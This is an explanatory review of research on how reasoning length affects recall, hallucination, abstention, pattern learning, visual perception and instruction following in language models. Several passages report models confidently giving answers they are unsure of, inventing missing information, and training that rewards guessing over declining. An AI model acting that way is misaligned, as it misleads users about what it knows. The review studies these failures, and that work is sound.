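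Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. However, the high-effort traces were over eight times as long on average. If the traces in this sample grew as much, the wrong answer appeared later at high effort, after about three times as many tokens. The model then kept writing for much longer, which gave it more opportunity to invent support for the answer.

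Voting among 15 separate attempts lowered the hallucination rate of all five models tested this way, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Accuracy hardly changed for most of them. The vote mainly produced more abstentions, which suggests that agreement between attempts is a useful sign of whether a model knows a fact.

### A little thinking compared with none

The flat results come from comparing longer thinking with shorter thinking. Zhao and colleagues also compared a little thinking with none and found that a little usually helped. The table shows their SimpleQA results in per cent, with declined answers calculated as the remainder. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal effort setting, which used no reasoning tokens in this test.

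| Model | Right, off / on | Wrong, off / on | Declined, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 / 41.4 | 24.5 / 14.9 | 55.4 / 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 / 22.1 | 82.4 / 40.6 | 2.6 / 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 / 22.4 | 29.1 / 48.1 | 58.3 / 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 / 25.9 | 37.5 / 46.3 | 39.5 / 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 / 3.3 | 77.1 / 30.0 | 19.1 / 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 / 3.4 | 48.6 / 33.1 | 47.4 / 63.5 |

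GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones with thinking on. GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate halved with about 300 tokens of thinking. The rate later rose by over 15 points, but it was still lower at high effort than with no thinking.

With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more questions, but about 30% of its attempts were right whether thinking was on or off. Qwen3-8B declined two thirds of the questions with thinking on, up from a fifth. It gave fewer than half as many false answers and almost as many right ones, an improvement that accuracy alone doesn't show. Claude's results are harder to compare because its thinking prompt also included an instruction to use its whole budget.

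Thinking helps models recall single facts, which is surprising because these require no deduction. To investigate why, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although few questions had that label.

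Part of the benefit came from computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% with reasoning off. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come merely from putting the model in thinking mode. In a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, a row of dots gave ordinary models almost no help with mathematics. On the corrected SimpleQA, the benefit grew as the filler lengthened to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384.

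The content of the trace accounted for most of the remaining gain. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had mentioned, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Recalling facts about a subject apparently makes it easier to retrieve another. It also creates a risk, because traces with invented facts more often ended in a wrong answer.

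Models may have a lot of knowledge to recover in this way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played its first concert but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first concert at that venue.

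GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. With thinking, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The benefit was largest for obscure facts and reversed questions. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers nearly always train on, so the share stored would probably be lower for material that appears only once or twice online.

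Reasoning models also don't seem to recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS 20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, where training had already taught the models to reason. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved recall further.

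### The most that thinking can recover

Zhao and colleagues use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits, to explain why the gains stop. If a question has m equally likely answers, the uncertainty about the correct one is log₂ m bits, or about 9.97 bits for 1,000 answers. The mutual information between A and B, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A.

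Call the correct answer A, the trained model M, everything the model writes while thinking T, and its final answer R. The model cannot look anything up, and its weights do not change while it thinks. Each new piece of text therefore depends only on the question, the earlier text, the model and chance. The correct answer can influence the text only through what training left in the model, and the final answer depends only on the question, the text and chance. This gives a chain:

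A → M → T → R

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, says that information about A can be lost at each link of such a chain but never gained:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

However long the model thinks, its answer cannot carry more information about the truth than training stored.

A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this limit into an error rate. Let e be the probability that the final answer is wrong, counting an abstention as wrong. After we see the final answer, our remaining uncertainty about the truth has two parts. Not knowing whether the answer is right adds at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, not knowing which answer is right adds at most log₂ m bits. The total is therefore at most 1 + e × log₂ m bits.

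The mutual information I(A; R) equals the original uncertainty, log₂ m, minus the remaining uncertainty. It follows that

e ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely answers and the model has stored nothing about the fact. The bound gives 1 − 1/9.97, so the model must fail at least 90% of the time. Blind guessing fails 99.9% of the time. The bound is loose because it counts the uncertainty about whether the answer is right as a full bit, when a blind guess is almost certainly wrong and that uncertainty is only about 0.01 bits.

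The theorem covers the extreme case in which nothing in the question favours one answer over another and other facts give no clue. This is rarely true of real questions. For example, if a model can recall roughly when a professor was most active, it can rule out most years for an award, and thinking may help it do so. Zhao and colleagues extend the bound to answers that are not equally likely, and note that many benchmark questions mix recall with reasoning.

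A more important limit is that the theorem concerns what the model has stored, not what it can retrieve with little or no thinking. If a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it, the theorem still allows more thinking to improve accuracy substantially. The findings by Calderon and colleagues suggest that this is common in the strongest models. Flat accuracy could therefore mean either that the facts are missing or that they are stored but longer thinking of the usual kind doesn't find them, and the theorem can't be used to tell which.

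The theorem does not predict more hallucinations either. In the example with 1,000 answers, the model can be right on at most about 10% of the questions. If it answers 30% of them, it must be wrong on at least about 20% of all questions, and if it answers 80%, on at least about 70%. If it declines every question, it gets none wrong. The theorem does not predict how often a model will answer, so it is consistent with both GPT-OSS 20B, which answered more when it thought for longer, and Grok-3 mini, which declined more.

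This limit no longer applies once a model can search, because search adds new information to its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find facts from BrowseComp-Plus. With a search tool, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens for no gain in accuracy, and its hallucination rate rose by over 10 percentage points.

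### Questions that have no answer

A closed-book question has a correct answer even if the model doesn't know it, but some questions have none. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much of a drug to give when the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but not mention the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets containing questions like this, along with questions that involve unsolved problems, false premises, recent events or matters of opinion. They also made math and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

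To measure the effect of reasoning training, one study compared two reasoning models with the instruct models they were built from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining by 24% on average. They were worse even on mathematics, where s1.1 was more accurate than its counterpart on answerable questions. In many failures, the model invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

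The models in each pair share a pretrained model and an architecture, but the result measures the effect of additional training, not of thinking. To test thinking more directly, the researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning at various points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With longer reasoning, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results at different effort levels. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

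Reasoning models often seem to notice when a question can't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues found that doubt appeared more often in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), researchers removed a necessary piece of information from questions. Reasoning models then wrote two to four times as many tokens as for complete questions, often rereading the wording and guessing what the user had meant. Many noticed the gap early but did not commit to that conclusion. Non-reasoning models wrote shorter responses and pointed out the gap quickly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but fail to abstain when it has none. If so, longer thinking is unlikely to help, since the model already has the information it needs to decline.

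#### The same weights, with thinking on and off

The best-controlled recent evidence comes from *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which uses 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 300 are about things that appeared in the game's documentation only after March 2025, such as copper horse armour, and 700 are about older content. A good response to a question about the new armour is that the model has no information about it.

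Thirteen of the models could run with thinking on or off. When they had no documents to consult, thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none. When thinking led a model to answer instead of correctly abstaining, it usually denied that the thing it was asked about existed. Models sometimes did this even when they had documents. With thinking on and passages from the older documentation in its prompt, Qwen3-32B falsely claimed, with no way of knowing, that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and so gave no protection.

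Whether such a response counts as a failure depends on the scoring. Thakur and colleagues count it as one because a model should allow for changes since its training. When they also accepted denials as abstentions, the measured effect of thinking changed. Under AbstentionBench's more generous rule, the judge accepts a response that corrects a mistaken assumption, such as the idea that leopards have wings. That rule is reasonable for facts that don't change, but not for a game that adds new items every few months. The *DeclineCraft* prompt also didn't mention that the game might have changed, and the researchers did not test whether such a warning would have prevented the denials.

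Giving models relevant documents made much more difference. When a search program supplied five passages from the older documentation, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, even though none of the passages contained the answer. With the passages supplied, thinking helped some models and hurt others. A model may detect a gap more easily when it has a list of horse armour that doesn't include copper than when it relies on memory alone.

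*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) also found that GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels than with no reasoning. The model received images with instructions for a robot, some of which it should have declined, for example because the object was missing or the description fitted several objects.

### System cards and leaderboards

Concern about hallucination in reasoning models spread in April 2025 with OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a report that accompanied the release of the two models. One of its tests was PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people. Willison (2025) reproduced the results on his blog:

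| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

All three models in the table are reasoning models, so comparing them can't show what reasoning does. Headlines nonetheless treated the newer o3's hallucination rate, twice that of o1, as evidence that reasoning causes hallucination. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 declined 37% of them and o3 only 8%. Answering more questions would partly explain why o3 had both more right answers and more wrong ones, but o3 would also have been wrong in 36% of its attempts, compared with 25% for o1. Willison noted that OpenAI appeared to have published no further details of the test.

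The same trade-off appears in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model abstains less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, and the two effects roughly cancel out in a score that counts both. The Claude Opus 5 system card describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. These findings are about particular reasoning models and, like the PersonQA results, do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

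Public leaderboards can compare effort levels. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book test with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly at its maximum effort and 66% one level below. Five months earlier, the GPT-5.5 results on Artificial Analysis' page for the test also differed by one point, at 57% and 56%.

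Raising effort from high to very high therefore adds very little to recall, even in models newer than those Zhao and colleagues tested. These comparisons don't show how much the first few hundred tokens of thinking contribute, and this can't be measured in GPT-6 Astra because it has no setting that turns reasoning off.

The leaderboard and Zhao and colleagues define hallucination rate differently. The leaderboard divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, while Zhao and colleagues divide them by all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 overall and answered 67% of questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 24% by Zhao and colleagues' definition and about 73% (24 out of 33) by the leaderboard's. A model can also get a low rate on the leaderboard by refusing nearly every question.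 The lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small non-reasoning model. In April, the lowest was 17%, from Grok 4.20, a reasoning model. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting right, wrong and declined answers together, which avoids the confusion.

### Does training reward guessing?

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models answer too readily because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining therefore scores no better than a wrong answer, so guessing is the better choice whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

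The group scoring used for DeepSeek-R1 shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a model declines a question in 15 of 16 attempts and makes a lucky guess in the other. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The lucky guess scores about +3.9 and each abstention about −0.26, so training makes guessing more likely and declining less likely. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the model had a better than even chance of being right. With a penalty of w points, that threshold is w/(1 + w).

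Some evidence supports this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3 from each stage of post-training and found that abstention got worse after the stage with verifiable rewards. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and that adding artificial unanswerable mathematics problems to the training reduced this effect. Rewarding efficient reasoning, however, made small reasoning models abstain better, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), which also found that such models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

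But rewards for right answers can't fully explain this. Tülu's ability to notice missing context had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues think the fine-tuning examples rarely included questions with missing context. In *DeclineCraft*, each model behaved differently with thinking on and off, even though both modes had the same training. Training may have taught models to find an answer specifically when they reason, but this would not explain why Qwen3-8B declined far more SimpleQA questions with thinking on.

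The prompt can matter more than extra thinking. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B hallucinated on 30% of SimpleQA questions when told to answer only when sure, and on more than 90% when Zhao and colleagues removed that instruction. On AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain also helped both reasoning and instruct models, without making them decline many more of the questions they should have answered.

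Training a model to abstain can make it decline too many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned to decline questions that its documents don't support. Its rate of correct abstention was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that did have answers. They found the same trade-off in two other models trained to abstain. All three abstained more often but were no better at distinguishing the questions they could answer from those they couldn't.

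## Does written reasoning harm pattern learning and visual perception?

Putting their thinking into words can make people worse at some tasks. For example, people who describe a stranger's face in detail may then find it harder to pick that face out of a line-up, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Reasoning models write out their working by design, so researchers have tested whether they do badly on the same kinds of task.

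### Tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models with and without written reasoning steps on versions of six psychology tasks in which deliberation makes people less accurate. Nobody can test a model on every task, so the paper used human failures as a guide to where written steps might also fail.

Written steps lowered scores on three of the six tasks: recognising faces, learning labels when most items follow a simple rule and a few break it, and judging whether strings of letters fit an artificial grammar. An artificial grammar is a set of hidden rules for producing strings. In a small made-up one, you start at point 1, choose one of the allowed letters, move to the point shown, and repeat until you reach "stop".

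| At point | Write | Then go to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 2 |
| 1 | V | 3 |
| 2 | M | 2 |
| 2 | T | 3 |
| 3 | R | 2 |
| 3 | S | stop |

The learner never sees this table, only some of the strings it produces, such as XTS, XMMTS, VRTS, VRMTS and XTRMTS, and then has to judge whether new strings are valid. VRMMTS is valid, but VMTS is not, because M can never come straight after V. A learner who has become used to the strings may sense that VMTS looks wrong, since the pair VM never appeared. But a learner who tries to state the rule might decide that valid strings start with X or V and end in TS, which fits every example but wrongly includes VMTS.

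The largest loss Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 percentage points, for the reasoning model o1-preview compared with GPT-4o, though the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

On the other three tasks, written steps sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. These tasks were spotting a contradiction between statements, predicting how far a glass of water can tilt before it spills, and choosing an apartment from a long list of features. The apartment task suggests that deliberation that hurts people's performance will hurt a model's only if the model shares the limitation responsible. People struggle to keep so many features in mind while they deliberate, but a model can refer back to the whole list in its prompt.

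### Learning a pattern from examples

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A prompt might contain three pairs of number lists, with the second list in each pair reversing the first, and then a new list whose partner the model must work out. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 ordinary chat models on 8,594 problems from nine datasets of this kind. The problems involved grids of symbols, number lists or translation into an artificial language. The examples showed only inputs and outputs, without the worked steps that Wei and colleagues had included in their prompts.

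Direct answers beat step-by-step answers by an average of 5.1 points, a relative difference of 20%, which implies scores of about 30% and 25%. Prompting for reasoning in two more elaborate ways lowered scores further. The loss was largest on the symbolic puzzles and smallest for strong models such as GPT-4o, which occasionally did as well with steps as without. The gap widened with more examples on the two datasets where the number of examples could be varied.

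Zheng and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first is that models are bad at stating the rule. On two datasets, the researchers asked models to infer the rule from examples and, separately, to apply the correct rule to a new case. Models were consistently worse at inferring than at applying. On one of the datasets, an artificial language called MiniSCAN, they got both stages right only 5.3% of the time, yet 16.7% of their step-by-step answers were correct. Many right answers therefore came with a wrong rule, as if the model had also picked up the pattern without stating it.

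Second, the reasoning text separates the answer from the examples. A direct answer came right after the examples and continued their format, whereas step-by-step reasoning typically put 150 to 500 tokens in between. To test whether this distance matters, Zheng and colleagues had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. In another experiment, they moved a model's written reasoning in front of the examples and asked for a direct answer, which improved accuracy substantially.

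Distance can't be the whole explanation, because models were still less accurate with the relocated reasoning than when they answered directly. On two datasets, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning about the problem, so the content of the reasoning must also have lowered accuracy.

The harm from irrelevant text contrasts with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who found that repeating "Let me think." improved recall on factual questions. Those questions give the model no examples to stay close to. The palindrome test by Larni and colleagues also fits this explanation, since reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples and hurt when it had one or four.

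Zheng and colleagues also argue that correct step-by-step answers come mostly from unstated pattern recognition. Among correct answers on MiniSCAN, cases where the stated rule was wrong but a direct answer was right were 3.6 times as common as cases where the rule was right but the direct answer was wrong. On a dataset of number lists, they were 7.5 times as common. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a high ratio may mean only that models rarely state the right rule. If a model states the right rule 5% of the time, answers directly with 20% accuracy, and the two are unrelated, the first kind of case will be 4.75 times as common as the second (0.95 × 0.20 against 0.05 × 0.80).

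#### Models trained to reason

Most of these results come from prompting ordinary models, but a reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it. Zheng and colleagues compared three reasoning models with four ordinary models that answered directly, using one dataset of each type. The only reasoning model compared with its non-reasoning counterpart was DeepSeek's R1, whose counterpart is V3. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

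| Dataset | Examples per problem | V3, direct answer | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, number and symbol patterns | 2 | 21.1 | 27.6 |
| MiniARC, grids of symbols | 2 to 8 | 27.5 | 28.9 |
| COGS, translation into an artificial language | 10 | 30.8 | 24.0 |
| Average | | 26.5 | 26.8 |

R1 did better on the puzzles and worse on translation, so the averages are almost equal. It did worse on the dataset with the most examples, which fits the distance explanation, but three datasets are too few to establish a trend. The other two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, averaged 13.5% and 18.7%, below all four non-reasoning models. However, neither had a matched counterpart, and the most closely related model to QwQ-32B in the test was more than twice its size.

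For someone choosing a model, the result is still unfavourable to reasoning, because the reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens and at best matched the direct answers. But the large deficit seen when ordinary models are prompted to reason nearly disappears in the one comparison between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning sibling, so it doesn't show that reasoning models in general do worse.

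### Associations and habits

If written reasoning weakens a model's associations, it should also weaken stereotypes, which a model learns from words that often appear together in its training text. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested this prediction in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, using a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure associations that people may not report.

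In one version, the model gets a mixed list of words about careers and family and labels each with a man's name or a woman's name. The score is the share of career words labeled with the man's name, plus the share of family words labeled with the woman's name, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotype. If the model gives the man's name to 6 of 7 career words and the woman's name to 5 of 7 family words, the score is 0.86 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.57. The researchers tested 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs for each model and condition.

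| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off / on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without / with a prompt for steps | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the measured bias in Claude, and o3 showed much less bias than GPT-4.1, though those are different models. Gemini and Llama hardly changed. If reasoning disrupted learned associations in general, all four comparisons should have shown some change.

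A second experiment used words without social meaning. Some, like "cause", are neutral in themselves but often appear near bad things, such as damage or illness, while others, like "restore", tend to appear near good ones. The models rated the two groups as equally neutral when asked directly, but still tended to pair the first with unpleasant words and the second with pleasant ones. Reasoning didn't significantly change this tendency in any model, though the tendency was slightly stronger with reasoning in the GPT and Claude comparisons.

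Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning makes some models apply values they learned in training. Developers train models to avoid racial and gender stereotypes, but not to treat "cause" and "restore" alike. The second experiment used only one set of words, so it could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a reduction as large as Claude's on stereotypes. So although the psychological account predicted the direction of the change in two cases, its explanation is probably wrong.

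Reasoning models also do well on some tests of implicit learning. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 300 short tests of whether earlier experience changes later behaviour without a reminder. In one, the model learns a made-up operation, a Ω b = 2a + b², and must use it correctly on the first attempt after 10 to 15 turns of misleading conversation. In another, a software tool fails repeatedly, and the model should avoid it when the same situation returns.

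DeepSeek-R1 came first with 65.3%, followed by Qwen3-32B with 64.1% and GPT-5 with 63.0%. The top six were all models that can reason, and GPT-4o scored 50.3%. The ranking can't show that reasoning helped, because it doesn't include R1's sibling V3 or any model run both with and without reasoning. Many of the tests also differ from artificial grammar tasks because the rule appears explicitly in the conversation, so a model can repeat it in its reasoning. The ranking does show that models that habitually write out long reasoning can do well on tasks that psychologists would call implicit.

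Written reasoning clearly helps on other tasks from the study of human judgment. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between gambles. With written reasoning, the models almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

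### What can go wrong with an image

A model that accepts images converts each one into a fixed set of tokens before it starts to write. It can't go back to the original image as it reasons, but it can draw on different image tokens. Poor results on images can reflect harm, where reasoning makes the model use the image less well, or a bottleneck, where the model can't extract the details it needs however long it reasons.

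Suppose a model reads the necessary details correctly in 10% of images and, when it does, reasons correctly half the time. It then answers 5% of the questions correctly. Perfect reasoning would raise that to only 10%, because the model would still misread the other 90% of images. Longer reasoning could do harm by reducing the share of images the model reads correctly. If that share fell from 10% to 4%, the model would answer at most 4% of the questions correctly, even with perfect reasoning.

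*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that as reasoning traces get longer, models rely less on what the image shows and more on what is usually true, and they describe things that aren't there. It attributes this to a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights all the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In longer traces, the image gets less of that weight.

Some decline in that share is unavoidable, because attention weights always add up to 1. If a model spread them evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 200 text tokens, the image would get 83% of the attention, falling to 19% after another 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The model could still return to the image whenever it needed a detail, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that it sees less.

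### One model gains and another loses

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a large gain and a large loss from higher reasoning effort. The test uses 20 simulated physics experiments. In one, a camera inside a moving vehicle shows a pendulum, a balloon and a ball, and the model must work out when the driver braked, accelerated or turned. Each question has seven images and six hidden events, and an answer counts only if all six are right. The table shows the results on 200 questions.

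| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Average output in tokens | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 59.5% | 520 | 8,192 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 67.0% | 1,266 | 8,192 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 74.0% | 3,330 | 8,192 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 15.5% | 1,841 | 6,144 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 21.5% | 5,345 | 6,144 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 8.0% | 5,870 | 6,144 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that extra effort may draw a model's attention to more details of the image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly. The token limit is a simpler explanation for Gemini's loss. Its responses at high effort averaged 5,870 tokens, close to the limit of 6,144, so more than half must have been longer than 5,500 tokens, and many were probably cut off.

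When a response ended without a usable answer, the researchers sent a follow-up request at low effort with room for 2,048 more tokens. In the high-effort runs, this raised the number of correct answers only from 12 to 16 out of 200. But a short follow-up may not make up for an interrupted analysis, and Gemini had improved between low and medium effort, when it had more room to finish. The fall to 8.0% is therefore poor evidence that reasoning harms perception.

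GPT-6.1 Sol stayed well below its limit on average, so its gain is easier to interpret. Between low and high effort, its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on an experiment with three pendulums of different lengths, but fell from 70% to 50% on one in which stress in a transparent material changes the pattern of light. Each experiment has only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two answers.

These puzzles require a lot of reasoning because the effects of one event can persist into later images, and the model has to separate old effects from new ones. Lin and colleagues classified 100 wrong answers from three models by their main error. The main error was misreading the image in 38 answers, failing to combine evidence across images in 31, and getting the physics wrong in 24. More reasoning could plausibly help with the last two kinds.

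Reasoning also helped models classify telescope alerts in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, though those alerts included written measurements as well as images.

### When the model can't see enough

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test that gives reasoning far less information to use. Its 85 questions cover 17 tasks, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph. The researchers designed the tasks so that no short description of the image would contain the answer. For example, twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, and a model that first summarises the picture in words will lose most of them.

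Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with reasoning off and 10.6% at its highest effort, which cost almost 100 times as much per question. It went from two correct answers to nine, a small enough increase that chance could account for much of it. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% when the researchers removed the image. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% at maximum effort, no better than at its lowest effort, which cost about a thirtieth as much.

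The errors also suggest a bottleneck. On path-following tasks, models usually went wrong within the first step or two, whereas errors caused by long reasoning should appear later. On counting tasks, models missed a larger share of the items as images became more crowded.

In two of the tasks, the model has to name the parts that differ between two pictures. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 found 27% of the real differences, but it also reported a difference in 21% of the identical parts, so it was doing little better than guessing. At medium effort and above, it found none of the real differences and stopped making false reports. Reasoning seems to have made the model answer "no difference" instead of guessing, while its perception stayed as poor as before.

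An AI agent can sometimes get around a bottleneck by using a different source of information. Zhang and colleagues let three agents write and run programs that measure the image. Claude Fable 5 then solved 50.6% of the questions, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. The agents did best when a program could cut out two shapes and compare them. They still struggled with questions that required following a path. GPT-5.5 solved only 1 of 25 such questions, and Opus 4.8 solved 3.

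However, tools don't reliably help. On CaveBench, one method that let Gemini 3.8 Flash crop and compare images raised its accuracy from 21.5% to 26.0%, while two others lowered it to 8.0% and 11.0%. An agent also needs to see well enough to notice when its program has failed. In one ActiveVision maze, a program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the resulting route even though the mistake was easy to see in the picture it had just produced.

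## Do reasoning models follow instructions and detect problems less reliably?

Researchers have reported that reasoning can make language models worse at following instructions and at detecting problems, though the size of the loss depends heavily on which models they compared and how they scored them. A rule such as "use no commas" is easy to understand, so a model that breaks it has usually failed to control its wording rather than misread the task. Companies also use language models to flag harmful messages or false statements, and a detector that raises too many false alarms is useless however accurate it is on average.

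### Rules about the form of an answer

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with rules that can depend on one another. In the main experiment, the researchers asked models to think step by step about the rules before answering. This lowered IFEval scores for all but one model and ComplexBench scores for all of them. Llama 3 8B had one of the largest losses, falling from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval.

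Scores fell much less for models trained to reason. On IFEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without thinking and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek's V3 scored 85.2% and R1 scored 83.3%. On ComplexBench, the gaps were under one point.

In one published failure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat the user's request and then write a magazine advert for a hotel-booking product, all without commas. With thinking on, Claude wrote a suitable advert and mentioned the comma ban in its trace, but it failed because its answer contained one comma, copied from the last sentence of the request. With thinking off, it left that sentence out and passed. Li and colleagues treat this as reasoning distracting a model from a simple rule, but on one reading of the prompt, the instructions to repeat the request and avoid commas contradict each other.

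Another example raises doubts about the scoring. Claude wrote an Italian haiku without commas but failed the no-commas rule because, according to Li and colleagues, its reasoning trace contained some. If the checking program graded other traces too, part of the reported loss comes from text the user never asked for. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested a separate question, whether models follow instructions about the trace itself, and found that fewer than 25% of traces from open reasoning models complied.

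To explain the losses, Li and colleagues measured how much of a model's attention weight fell on the words stating the rules as it wrote its answer. This weight was usually lower after reasoning. As with images, some decline is unavoidable because the same total is spread over more text. The stronger evidence is that the drop was larger when reasoning had led the model to break a rule, though this is only a correlation, and the published plots cover models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

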